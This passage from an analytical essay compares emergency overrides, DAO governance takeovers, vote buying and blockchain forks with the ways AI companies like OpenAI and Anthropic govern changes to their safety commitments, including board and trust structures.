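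Critics worried less about these thieves than about whose assets the council might freeze next. Michael Egorov, founder of the exchange Curve, objected that a network on which a council can freeze anyone is not neutral infrastructure. A government could order the same twelve people to freeze a dissident's savings. This objection is strong because it applies even to an honest council. Once everyone knows that the council can move anyone's assets, its members can no longer refuse an order by saying it is impossible.

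In an early poll, the DAO's members voted 90.96 percent in favor of returning the ether frozen in April to the victims, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). After a US court restricted the transfer, they held a second vote on a version the court would accept. L2BEAT's governance team disagreed that outside pressure had determined the outcome, writing in the forum thread on that vote, *[Constitutional] AIP*, that the court had not compelled the DAO to choose this course. That is true of the DAO's final decision, but the court could restrict the ether only because the council had already moved it somewhere the DAO controlled.

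The freezes may also be unfair to people with smaller losses. Someone who loses $3,000 to a thief on Arbitrum cannot expect nine council members to alter the Inbox or offer them unlimited legal protection afterward. If the council has no published standard for when it will act, well-connected victims with large losses are likely to get most of the help.

Many people who supported the April freeze asked for such a standard. Forum members wanted to know what conditions justified bypassing a vote, who could request it, and when the power would end. Capozzalo and Russo proposed that the council commit in advance to objective triggers, such as published evidence linking money to a group under sanctions. The DAO would then have to approve any freeze within a fixed time, or the freeze would reverse automatically.

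Automatic reversal would stop the council from holding an innocent person's money indefinitely. But if too few token holders voted in time, it would return stolen money to a thief, who could move it immediately. A safer version would automatically return the money only if nobody had shown evidence of theft to an independent reviewer, though the reviewer would also need oversight.

### Solend and Sui

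A vote can authorize a worse override than a council would. Solend was a lending service on the Solana blockchain. In June 2022, one borrower had deposited about 5.7 million SOL, Solana's currency, and borrowed about $108 million against it. The price of SOL was falling, and if it reached $22.30, Solend's software would automatically start selling the deposit on public exchanges, beginning with about $21 million worth. The company behind Solend feared that such a large sale would crash the price and leave other users with losses.

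On June 19, the company proposed taking temporary control of the borrower's account to sell the SOL privately. The vote lasted only hours and passed with about 97 percent support, most of it from a single wallet. The borrower had stolen nothing and broken none of Solend's rules. After an outcry, members voted the next day to cancel the decision and to require future votes to last at least a day. The company never took over the account. The borrower soon moved part of the debt to another service, and Solend introduced a limit on how much one account could borrow.

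The danger to Solend's other users was real, but it came from a rule Solend had chosen. Solend had let one person borrow too much and then tried to make that person bear the consequences of correcting the mistake. A limit on new loans would have been fairer, although by June 19 it would have been too late to deal with the existing loan.

The case of Sui, another blockchain, was closer to Arbitrum's. In May 2025, thieves took about $220 million from Cetus, Sui's largest exchange, and moved about $60 million of it to Ethereum. The validators, who run the computers that confirm Sui's transactions, then refused to process anything from the two addresses holding most of the rest. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news service, researchers at the exchange Bybit later listed Sui among ten networks where validators or foundations could restrict an account by changing their settings.

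This stopped about $160 million from moving but did not return it. Validators and people who had locked up Sui's currency then voted on whether to recover the money, and those with about 91 percent of the voting power supported doing so. An update to Sui's software made it possible to transfer the money from those two addresses without the thieves' keys, into a wallet that Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security auditor controlled jointly. Neither Sui nor Arbitrum reversed any confirmed transactions.

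### What makes an override defensible?

These cases suggest five questions about any override: how much it can affect, how many people must agree, when it ends, who finds out, and who reviews it. The forum members who questioned Arbitrum's council raised most of these. The table applies all five to the three cases.

| | Arbitrum, October 2026 | Solend, June 2022 | Sui, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
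| **Scope** | Assets at one address linked to a theft | The whole account of a borrower who had broken no rule | Two addresses linked to a theft |
| **Threshold** | 9 of 12 council members to freeze | A token vote that one wallet dominated | Enough validators to block transactions |
| **Expiry** | The changed code lasted for one transaction; the freeze had no end date | Until the loan reached a safe level | The freeze lasted until the vote on recovery |
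| **Publicity** | A public report the same day | A few hours' notice | Public announcements and a public vote |
| **Review** | A token vote before release | A second vote after the outcry | A vote before the money moved |

Solend's override had a defined end, but it was the least defensible because it had the wrong target and the vote ended too quickly for anyone, including the borrower, to respond. More votes would not have fixed its scope. If a majority can take an innocent person's property whenever its own money is at risk, people have little reason to trust the rules.

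Arbitrum's freeze does well on publicity and on separating the people who seize assets from those who decide what happens to them, but less well on scope. Although the council targeted one address, it could have used the same nine signatures to change any balance on the network. A narrower contract could let the council freeze an address for 30 days and do nothing else. The council would then need a vote to handle unforeseen emergencies, including most software flaws, which is a good reason to keep some broader power. Requiring more signatures for the broader power would be a reasonable compromise.

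The ability to reverse an override matters as much as any of these. A wrongly frozen account can be reopened, perhaps with compensation. If the council had sent the assets directly to Binance and then learned they belonged to someone else, the DAO would have had to ask for them back.

### Who can make an exception for an AI model?

AI developers also have people who can set safety rules aside. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group advised on whether safeguards were sufficient, the company's leaders decided, and a board committee could overrule the leaders. OpenAI could relax its requirements because of a careless competitor if it confirmed that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledged the adjustment.

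Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated officer made the final decisions about deployment and informed the board and the company's oversight trust.

These arrangements are weaker than Arbitrum's council because everyone who can approve an exception works for the company or helps govern it. Arbitrum's members also have ties to the network, but token holders can vote them out. The public has no similar power over an AI company's executives, even though it would bear most of the harm from a bad decision.

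An AI company can also make an exception in a private meeting, whereas nobody can change a contract on Ethereum without leaving a public record. The company may not even regard its decision as an exception. If its framework requires "sufficient" safeguards, its leaders can conclude that the existing ones are sufficient, and then no duty to announce an exception applies. California requires large developers to publish material changes to their frameworks, with reasons, within 30 days, but a generous interpretation of an unchanged framework may not count as a change.

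Arbitrum's council acted quickly to freeze money, and a mistake would have left it frozen until a vote, whereas an exception to a safety framework normally allows something to go ahead, and a mistake may be impossible to undo. A company therefore has a good case for letting one senior safety officer halt a release immediately, but a much weaker case for letting a few executives approve one overnight.

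Real emergencies could still call for release. Suppose criminals are using an unknown flaw to shut down hospitals, and a developer has an unreleased model that could find and repair it. The framework forbids deployment because the same model could help attackers. A defensible exception might give the affected hospitals' security teams supervised access for two weeks. It would need approval from people the company does not employ, immediate notice to the government's cybersecurity agency, and a public report once publication no longer helped the criminals. A company that only wanted to match a competitor's launch could not easily meet those conditions, because it would want to give everyone lasting access.

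An expiry date works here only because the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can cut off access. If it gave the hospitals the weights, the exception would last as long as anyone had a copy.

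## How is the power to change the rules captured?

Token holders elect Arbitrum's security council, so anyone who controlled enough tokens could eventually choose its members. Most DAOs give token holders similar authority over the organization's money, code or both. How hard that authority is to seize depends on how many people hold the tokens and how many of them vote.

### Who votes in a DAO?

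In *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance*, Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer (2022) collected data on the token holders, delegates, proposals and votes of three large DAOs. A majority of the delegated votes required at least 8 delegates at Compound, 11 at the exchange Uniswap and 18 at ENS, which registers names on Ethereum. However, these powerful delegates rarely changed the outcome of a vote.

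Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2023) extended the work to 21 DAOs in *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* and found that in most of them fewer than ten participants could form a majority. The analysis company Chainalysis looked at token holdings instead and reported in 2022 that less than 1 percent of holders had 90 percent of the voting power across ten major DAOs.

These studies count blockchain addresses, not people. An exchange may keep thousands of customers' tokens at one address, which makes ownership look more concentrated than it is. One person can also spread tokens over many addresses, which hides concentration. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposed treating everyone who reliably votes together as one bloc. One version of its measure depends only on the largest bloc's share of the votes, *m*, and equals −log₂ *m*. Ten independent delegates with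 10 percent each would score 3.3. If six of them always followed the same investor, the largest bloc would have 60 percent and the score would fall to 0.7, although each address would still have 10 percent.

Turnout is low partly because voting takes effort and brings little reward. A member with 0.01 percent of the tokens who votes to stop a $10 million theft saves at most $1,000 of their own money, and only if their vote decides the result. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) adds that transaction fees make voting on the blockchain expensive. Voting on an ordinary website avoids the fees, but somebody could tamper with its database.

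### When does an attack pay?

An attack is profitable when the votes cost less, for as long as the attacker needs them, than what they control. Let *n* be the number of votes needed, *c* the cost of controlling one vote for long enough, *V* the value the attacker could take and *s* the chance of success. Leaving aside any punishment, the attack pays if

*sV* > *nc*.

The number *n* depends on the quorum and the expected opposition, and may be far below half of all tokens. The cost *c* may be far below a token's price, because an attacker can borrow the tokens, or buy them and sell them afterward.

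The imaginary DAO described earlier had ten million tokens and a quorum of 400,000. Suppose each token costs $20, the treasury holds $50 million, and 150,000 votes oppose the attacker. The attacker then needs 400,000 tokens, worth $8 million. Buying them and selling them at half price after the theft would cost $4 million. Borrowing them for ten days at 20 percent annual interest would cost about $44,000. All the tokens are worth $200 million, four times as much as the treasury, but that gives little protection if most holders don't vote.

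Higher turnout protects more against attackers who buy tokens than against those who borrow them. If three million votes opposed the attacker, buying enough tokens to win and then selling them at half price would cost about $30 million. Borrowing them would cost only about $330,000, although there might not be anyone willing to lend that many.

Attackers can also acquire votes by accident. The Binance thieves held ARB equal to about half the quorum for the vote on returning the money.

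### Four takeovers

Beanstalk issued a token meant to stay worth one dollar and gave votes to people who deposited assets. Members normally voted for about a week, but an emergency rule let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal after one day. In April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's assets to themselves, alongside one to donate $250,000 to Ukraine. A day later, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which needs no collateral because the transaction fails unless the borrower repays the loan within it.

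The attacker deposited the borrowed money, received more than two-thirds of the votes, carried out the proposal, took the assets and repaid the loan, all in that one transaction. The loan cost about $900,000 at the main lender's rate of 0.09 percent. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, and the attacker got away with about $76 million. Beanstalk counted the votes people held at that moment, so holding them for a few seconds was enough. Its founders had meant the emergency rule to speed up repairs, but it left no time for anyone to object.

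In February 2022, an attacker took over Build Finance, a small DAO that funded new projects, without using a flash loan. The attacker accumulated the DAO's tokens and proposed to take control of the contract that issued them. Members noticed and defeated a first attempt, but too few voted against the second. The attacker then issued large numbers of new tokens and exchanged them in trading pools for about $470,000 of other people's money. In terms of the condition, *V* was small, but *n* was even smaller.

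In May 2023, an attacker took control of the Tornado Cash DAO by getting honest members to approve a deceptive proposal. The proposal supposedly used the same code as an earlier one, which had penalized operators suspected of cheating. Members overlooked an added function that let the attacker delete the proposal's contract and put different code at the same address. The attacker made the switch after the vote, and the DAO ran the new code, which gave the attacker 1.2 million votes. The attacker sold some of the DAO's tokens but later proposed returning control, and the members agreed.

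The DAO had a timelock, but the harmful code was not there yet during the delay, so members could not have found it by reading more carefully. They could only have noticed that the proposal allowed its code to be replaced. If the voting contract had compared the code with the version members approved, it would not have run the replacement.

Compound's Proposal 289 passed in an ordinary vote, without any trick. In July 2024, a group called the Golden Boys, led by a trader known as Humpy, asked the DAO to put 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, into an investment product the group had designed. Members had rejected earlier versions, and a security adviser to Compound had warned that the group was buying tokens to win votes. The count was 682,191 votes to 633,636. The votes cast represented only 13 percent of all COMP, and the votes in favor represented less than 7 percent.

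The winning votes came from tokens worth about $33 million at the time, but their owners still had the tokens afterward. The opponents lost by 48,555 votes, or about $2.3 million worth of COMP. Critics also feared that the group would gain the votes attached to the 499,000 COMP, which would have given it nearly twice as many votes as the opposition had cast.

Compound's two-day timelock left time to negotiate. Humpy's side canceled the proposal in return for a plan to share some of Compound's income with people who locked up COMP. Humpy described the proposal as a way for COMP holders to earn a return, and the group had followed Compound's rules, so this case is harder to call theft than the others. But the members who opposed the proposal had to offer a concession to keep money that already belonged to the DAO.

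### Buying votes in secret

An attacker can also pay token holders for their votes without borrowing or buying the tokens. In April 2025, a buyer paid about 5 ether, roughly $10,000, for about 19 million ARB votes in an Arbitrum committee election. The tokens carrying those votes were worth about $6.5 million. The buyer used LobbyFi, an open market, so other members could see the purchase and argue about it.

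Daian, Kell and colleagues (2018) described a way to hide such deals in *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs*. In a traditional election, the secret ballot makes bribery unreliable because voters cannot prove how they voted. In a dark DAO, the buyer doesn't need to trust the seller. The seller keeps the key to their tokens inside protected hardware, which runs a program that lets the seller spend the tokens and the buyer cast the votes. The hardware certifies to the buyer that this program is running, and the program pays the seller. To everyone else, the vote looks like any other. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) built working prototypes.

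Such votes could cost very little. Suppose a member of the imaginary DAO has 1,000 tokens, worth $20,000, and a successful attack would halve their value. If the member thinks these votes have a one-in-10,000 chance of deciding the result, the expected loss from selling them is only $1, so a $5 bribe would be enough. Four hundred such members could supply the whole quorum for $2,000, and each would lose $10,000 when the attack succeeded. Many people would refuse out of loyalty or suspicion, but the attacker needs only 4 percent of the tokens.

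Tan and colleagues see a conflict between preventing vote buying and protecting privacy. Private voting would help members decide sensitive matters such as a colleague's pay, but the tools that hide a member's vote from colleagues could also hide a cartel. One proposed defense would require voters to prove that they fully control their own keys, so that no program could vote on a buyer's behalf. This would add a step to voting, which most members already skip, and would not stop someone from paying a friend for their vote.

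### Which defenses would have worked?

The next table compares five defenses with the four takeovers. The judgments are inferences from how each one happened.

| Defense | Beanstalk | Build Finance | Tornado Cash | Proposal 289 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count tokens held at an earlier moment | Stops the flash loan | Little help | Little help | Compound already did this |
| Longer delay before a change takes effect | Lets depositors leave | Gives members time to notice | Helps only if somebody finds the trick | Gives more time to bargain |
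| Veto by a trusted group | Stops it, given time to act | Stops it | Stops it if the group notices | Stops it, but overrules a valid vote |
| Active delegates | Little help against $1 billion | Could outvote the attacker | Little help if they are also fooled | Could outvote the group |
| One vote per person | Stops the flash loan | Helps if enough people vote | Little help | Makes buying tokens useless |

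The simplest defense is to count tokens at an earlier moment, called a snapshot. This stops attackers from voting with flash loans, which cannot last from one block to the next. But it may help a richer attacker, who can buy tokens just before the snapshot and sell them before the vote ends. A DAO can prevent this by requiring voters to lock their tokens until the decision takes effect. The attacker would then lose money if the price fell, though honest members might vote even less often if they could not sell.

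A group with veto power can stop all four attacks if it has time to act. But an attacker who cannot win a vote may try to bribe or hack the group's members, and the members may block changes that threaten their own position. A group that can only cancel proposals is safer than one that can also pass them, because an attacker who captures it can keep bad rules in place but cannot write new ones. Some systems instead let users who have deposited money delay a vote they oppose.

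Delegation lets small holders assign their votes to people who have time to read proposals, but it also gives an attacker fewer people to persuade. Madhwal and colleagues found that one delegate could often meet the quorum alone, so a DAO can record good turnout and still depend on a single person's honesty.

Giving each person one vote requires a way to tell people apart. So does quadratic voting, in which the number of votes is the square root of the number of tokens, a rule meant to limit the power of the rich. Without reliable identity checks, a person can get more votes by splitting tokens among several addresses and posing as several people. Someone with 10,000 tokens at one address gets 100 votes, but dividing them equally among 100 addresses yields 10 votes from each, or 1,000 in total.

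### Buterin's case against coin voting

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued in *Moving Beyond Coin Voting Governance* (2021) that DAOs should stop relying on tokens to allocate votes. He thought the system favored wealthy holders over users and developers, who may have different interests. His deeper objection was that markets can separate a token's vote from its financial interest. Someone who borrows tokens can vote with them but loses nothing if they become worthless. He suggested that takeovers had been rare partly because lending markets were immature and communities still had some public spirit. He recommended limiting what votes can do, giving votes to people or to proven contributors, and making voters individually responsible for bad decisions.

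The investor Fred Ehrsam had earlier defended formal voting on blockchains in *Blockchain Governance* (2017), partly because informal methods leave much of the power with developers and network operators. Other defenders say token holders have a reason to vote carefully because they lose money if the project fails. Tokens are also hard to fake, unlike identities. Evidence from Fritsch and colleagues partly supports the defenders, since the biggest delegates could have dominated those three DAOs but seldom did.

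The financial argument for token voting is weaker than it sounds, because a group with 7 percent of the tokens bears only about 7 percent of the cost of emptying the treasury. If the group takes $24 million, its share of the loss is under $2 million, so it gains unless the theft also destroys much of its tokens' value. Buterin was right that token voting is unsafe where a vote can move a large treasury. It may be good enough for decisions that offer little to steal, such as the wording of a mission statement.

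Token voting would be a poor way to decide changes to an AI safety pledge. A competitor or an impatient investor could buy enough votes to weaken the pledge, at a price far below its value to the public, and most of the people it protects would have no tokens. Existing developers avoid this by leaving amendments to boards and executives, but people have found other ways to overcome boards.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

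A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI in 2023, and investors in its commercial arm had no vote on who ran the company. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. On November 17, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many of them also had money at stake, because the dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion.

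Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board still had the legal power to dismiss him, and nobody had outvoted it or broken its rules. But using that power might have left it in charge of a company with few employees and no major investor.

This was not a clear test of a safety pledge. A law firm's review later concluded that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. The directors also explained so little that employees had good reason to doubt them. Still, a board that tried to enforce an expensive pause would face the same threat, even if it had better reasons.

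OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. When OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 percent. The foundation could appoint and remove all of the new company's directors. But largely the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's power over the company depended on directors being willing to overrule their own decisions.

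### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic protects its board differently. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its October 2026 application to sell shares on the stock market, explains that these shares, called Class T, let the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. The board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the trust indirectly chooses most of the people who can weaken or strengthen it.

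The trust's power has limits. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, had reported days earlier that the trust could block important decisions. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) read the company's charter more closely and found that Anthropic only had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the trust could respond through its directors.

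According to loops, the trust lacked a majority of sitting directors in early October because one of its four seats on the seven-seat board had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Amodei, breaking ties. If the board had split evenly on whether to relax a safeguard, he could have decided the matter. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat, just as DAO members can prevent some takeovers by voting.

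Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so nobody can buy a seat, but three like-minded trustees could shape the trust for many years. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees serving in October as the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security institute, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the trust looked well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. The trustees may need outside experts to tell them whether a revised threshold corrects an error or weakens a commitment.

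### Who can overrule the trust?

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by Anthropic's outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust arrangement without the trustees' agreement. The required supermajority would grow over time, as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful. This gave investors a remedy against reckless trustees early on and would make the commitment harder to change later.

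Anthropic did not say how large the supermajority was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders might therefore be able to overrule or abolish the trust quite easily. AI Lab Watch later obtained the charter from the state of Delaware. Its post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gave the thresholds for some changes but said that the main concerns remained. By October 2026, loops had found no provision in the charter that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share to an ordinary one required the trust's consent. Any power to dismantle the trust had to be in a separate agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

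Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the agreement became public with the stock market filing. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This makes the trust a stronger check on outside investors than on the people who run the company. The power to overrule the trust could be useful if the trustees behaved badly. But founders and employees are the people who would most want to lift a pause if they thought the trustees were being too cautious, and OpenAI's founders and employees took the same side within days.

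The founders also have considerable power. A company owned by the seven of them will receive one Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and on the directors that the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more stock cannot dilute this vote, and Lichtenberg calculates that the founders could give away 98 percent of their shares and still keep it. If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, so investors would decide. The share disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of the founders for 90 days.

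The trust's share has no expiry date, but Anthropic has planned for the possibility that it will end or change hands. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL, quotes the filing's aim to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose. Once the founders' share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms. If the trust's power had also ended, a hostile buyer would normally need two annual elections to replace a majority, a delay that would work like a very long timelock.

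Amodei used a similar argument about the safety policy itself. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply to a critic, in which he defended the changes in version 3.0 as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a good reason to let someone amend a pledge, but not to give that power to people who gain financially when the pledge gets weaker. The trustees are the only people in Anthropic's structure whose position is designed to avoid that conflict, which is a strong reason to require their consent for any weakening of the policy.

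### Shareholders, staff and investors

Anthropic's public shareholders look most like token holders, since anyone can buy a Class A share with one vote. But Class A shares together carry at most 49.9 percent of the general vote while the founders' share exists, and their holders cannot elect the trust's directors. An attacker who bought every share on the market would still not control the board. In terms of the attack condition, the deciding votes are not for sale, so the attacker would have to win over the trustees or the founders.

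OpenAI employees will receive Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters and have no financial value. Rijo reports that an employee's Class E shares disappear if the employee joins a rival. This prevents a competitor from hiring people for their votes, and makes a market in these votes much less likely than one in governance tokens. Many employees also own ordinary stock, though, so they share investors' interest in a high share price. Their greatest power over OpenAI's board comes from their work, because losing its researchers would hurt the company far more than losing thousands of small token holders would hurt a DAO.

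Anthropic deliberately separates votes from financial stakes, the separation that worried Buterin. Its Class F and Class T shares carry votes but no right to profits, and two charities have permanently given its chief executive the right to vote their shares. Buterin feared that voters without a financial stake would do damage because they would not bear the losses. Anthropic's trust relies on the opposite idea, that people without a stake are free to put safety before profit. Both can be true, because Buterin was worried about anonymous borrowers, while the trustees are known individuals with legal duties and reputations to protect.

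Large investors may have influence even without votes. Amazon and Google hold mainly Class N shares, which normally carry no votes, and Amazon has agreed to limit its stake to 12 percent. But both supply computing power that Anthropic needs, and Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic's board paused a profitable model and revenue fell short, the company could lose funding it needed for both safety work and new models.

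## What do forks show about the limits of a binding rule?

People who lose a dispute over a blockchain's rules can fork the system instead of accepting the result. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) treats such forks as a standard method of governance. One of its examples is Bitcoin, which split in two when its users could not agree on upgrades. A fork can also release people from a rule that nobody inside the system can change, as one did for Ethereum's users in 2016.

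### The theft from The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that a German company, Slock.it, launched on Ethereum on April 30, 2016. Investors exchanged ether for tokens and voted on which projects to support. In about four weeks they put in $150 million worth of ether, 14 percent of the total supply, according to Ethereum Classic's *Genesis*, a history by people who opposed the later fork.

Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) explained that an investor who wanted to withdraw money had to "split" from the fund by moving ether into a new child DAO. The ether stayed there for 27 days, and converting it back took several more weeks.

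The flaw was in the split function, which sent the departing investor a payment before setting that investor's balance to zero. Suppose an attacker had 100 ether in the fund and used a program to request a split. The DAO would move 100 ether to the child DAO and then make a small payment to the attacker's program, which would respond by requesting another split. The balance would still be 100, so The DAO would move another 100 ether. Twenty rounds would move 2,000 ether in a single transaction.

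On June 17, an attacker took about 3.6 million ether this way, worth around $53 million. Friendly hackers then used the same flaw to move the rest of the fund, originally worth about $100 million, out of the attacker's reach. The waiting period acted as an accidental timelock that prevented anyone from withdrawing the stolen ether before July 14, so Ethereum's users had almost four weeks to decide what to do.

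### The soft fork and the hard fork

On the day of the theft, Buterin's *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) presented a proposal for a soft fork, in which updated software refuses some transactions that the old software would accept. Miners, who then ran the computers that confirmed Ethereum's transactions, would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child DAOs. This would have frozen the stolen ether without returning it.

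Two days before the freeze was due to begin, Hacking Distributed (2016) showed that the freeze would expose the whole network to attack. Ethereum normally charges for computation even if the transaction fails. Under the soft fork, miners would often have had to run a transaction to find out whether it touched The DAO, and if it did, they would have had to discard it without collecting a fee. An attacker could therefore submit a program that performed a million useless calculations and then called The DAO. The attacker could offer an enormous fee, so that miners would choose this program first, and never have to pay it. As a result, miners might have produced mostly empty blocks. The Ethereum Foundation's own warning the same day, Lange's *Security Alert* (2016), pointed out that miners could still vote the soft fork down, and its supporters abandoned it.

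The alternative was a hard fork, a rule change that makes the new software incompatible with the old. At a chosen block, the new software would move all the ether in The DAO and its child DAOs to a recovery contract, where investors could exchange 100 DAO tokens for one ether. The fork reversed no earlier transactions, though people often call it a rollback.

Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could decide whether to fork. An informal poll called Carbonvote would determine whether Geth, the foundation's main software, followed the fork by default. Ether owners had one vote per ether, and about 87 percent of votes favored the fork. Buterin (2017), in *Blockchain Governance Considerations*, put turnout at only 4.5 percent of all ether. According to Ethereum Classic's history, turnout was 6 percent, voting closed within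 12 hours of the announcement, and one address cast a quarter of the votes.

That address probably did not decide the result, because even if it voted for the fork, about 83 percent of the other votes did too. The low turnout is a more serious problem, since the votes in favor represented only about 4 or 5 percent of all ether.

The hard fork took effect on July 20. It moved about 12 million ether, and roughly 85 percent of miners followed it, according to Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016). Investors had recovered about 4.5 million ether by the time he wrote that day.

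### The network that refused

Some miners kept running the old rules, and their network became Ethereum Classic. Everyone who had owned ether before the fork owned the same amount on both networks after it. Many supporters of the fork sold their Classic ether for as little as 1% of the new ether's price. Within about a week, Classic ether had risen to 40% of that price.

The split caused problems that few people had prepared for. A payment signed on one network was usually valid on the other, so a person who sent a shop 10 of the new ether could also lose 10 Classic ether if anyone copied the signed payment to Ethereum Classic. Buterin's *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016) advised users to separate their two holdings before doing anything with their Classic ether. The attacker also kept about 3.5 million of the stolen ether on Ethereum Classic.

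### Was the code the agreement?

Opponents of the fork said that "code is law", meaning that users of a smart contract agree to whatever it permits. Fortune (2016) quoted an anonymous letter in which someone claiming to be the attacker said they had "rightfully claimed" the ether by using a feature of the program. The DAO's own terms supported this reading. They gave the code precedence over any description of it, and included a warning that investors could lose everything in an unforeseen attack.

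But those terms applied only to The DAO's investors. Ethereum's miners had never promised to keep running the same software. If the only law is what software allows, the fork was lawful too, since the old software couldn't stop people from installing a new version.

A better argument for refusing the fork is that Ethereum's website had promised "unstoppable applications", and many people had built them because they believed that nobody would interfere. The fork showed that a large enough group could interfere, and would probably do so for people with influence. All eleven of The DAO's curators, who screened its proposals, had worked for the Ethereum project or its foundation.

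Supporters of the fork believed the community's purpose should come before the wording of a program. Minn describes the dispute as one between a contract's original intent and its literal language. The supporters were clearly right about the intent of The DAO. Its investors had put in money to fund projects, and nobody had designed the split function to pay a departing investor twenty times over.

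It is less clear whose purpose counted. Most ether was held outside The DAO, and those holders might have cared more about a neutral network than about the investors' losses. Critics called the fork a bailout, which is only partly fair. The investors got their own ether back at nobody else's expense, but everyone shared the damage to Ethereum's credibility.

Ethereum Classic's history also argues that the fork was unnecessary. The friendly hackers already controlled 70 percent of the ether and could have pursued the rest from one child DAO to the next until the attacker gave up. This might have worked, but a single missed deadline would have been enough for the attacker to succeed. Hacking Distributed expected investors to lose 30 to 100 percent without a fork.

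The fork was a reasonable remedy because the ether's owners were easy to identify and it had not yet passed to anyone else. The procedure for deciding on the fork was poor, because a poll that ended within hours cannot show what a community wants. Adoption by 85 percent of miners is also weaker evidence of support than it seems, since Geth favored the fork by default.

*Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) discusses what happened to the 12.72 percent who voted against the fork. They could keep all their ether under the old rules, an option most outvoted shareholders don't have, but they lost the foundation's support, most of the developers and the name.

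### Steem and Hive

Four years later, the users of another blockchain left to escape a new owner. Steem ran a social network that paid people for popular posts. Its token holders elected twenty main witnesses, who confirmed transactions and decided which software the network used. In February 2020, Justin Sun, the founder of the blockchain company TRON, bought Steemit, the company behind the main website. The purchase gave him about a fifth of all Steem tokens by most accounts, or 30 percent according to *SoK*, a 2024 survey of attacks on DAOs. Users had understood that Steemit would spend these tokens on development and not vote with them. The witnesses did not trust Sun to honor that understanding, so they updated the software to freeze the tokens.

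On March 2, the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex voted for Sun's candidates with their customers' tokens. Those candidates replaced all twenty witnesses and lifted the freeze. Binance and Huobi soon withdrew their votes and denied that anyone had bribed them, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020). Several Steemit employees resigned, including the lead blockchain developer. ForkLog reported that Sun denied wanting to take over the network and said he was protecting "the sanctity of private property".

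He had a point, because he had paid for his tokens and had not misused any of them when the witnesses froze them. But the exchanges' customers had not chosen either side, and the vote locked up their tokens for weeks.

The exchanges' votes were hard to resist because Steem applied election results automatically, so nobody could exclude any votes. For this reason, Buterin had recommended keeping such votes advisory. Carbonvote's organizers kept a list of known exchange addresses and ignored their votes, and users could have rejected the poll if the list had been unfair.

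Many of Steem's users left on March 20 for a new blockchain called Hive. Its founders copied Steem's posts, accounts and balances, but left out Sun's tokens and those of other accounts that had backed his witnesses. The excluded people kept their tokens on Steem, but those tokens were worth less once much of the community had gone. In May, Steem's remaining witnesses took tokens worth about $5 million from dozens of accounts, many of them owned by people who had supported Hive.

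Ethereum's fork changed only the balances of The DAO and its child DAOs. Hive's founders also excluded people because of how they had voted. That may have been necessary to keep Sun from taking over Hive as well, but it shows how much power the people who prepare the copy have. Someone with a large holding and unpopular opinions has reason to fear a fork even if the original contract is immutable.

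### Leaving with a share of the treasury

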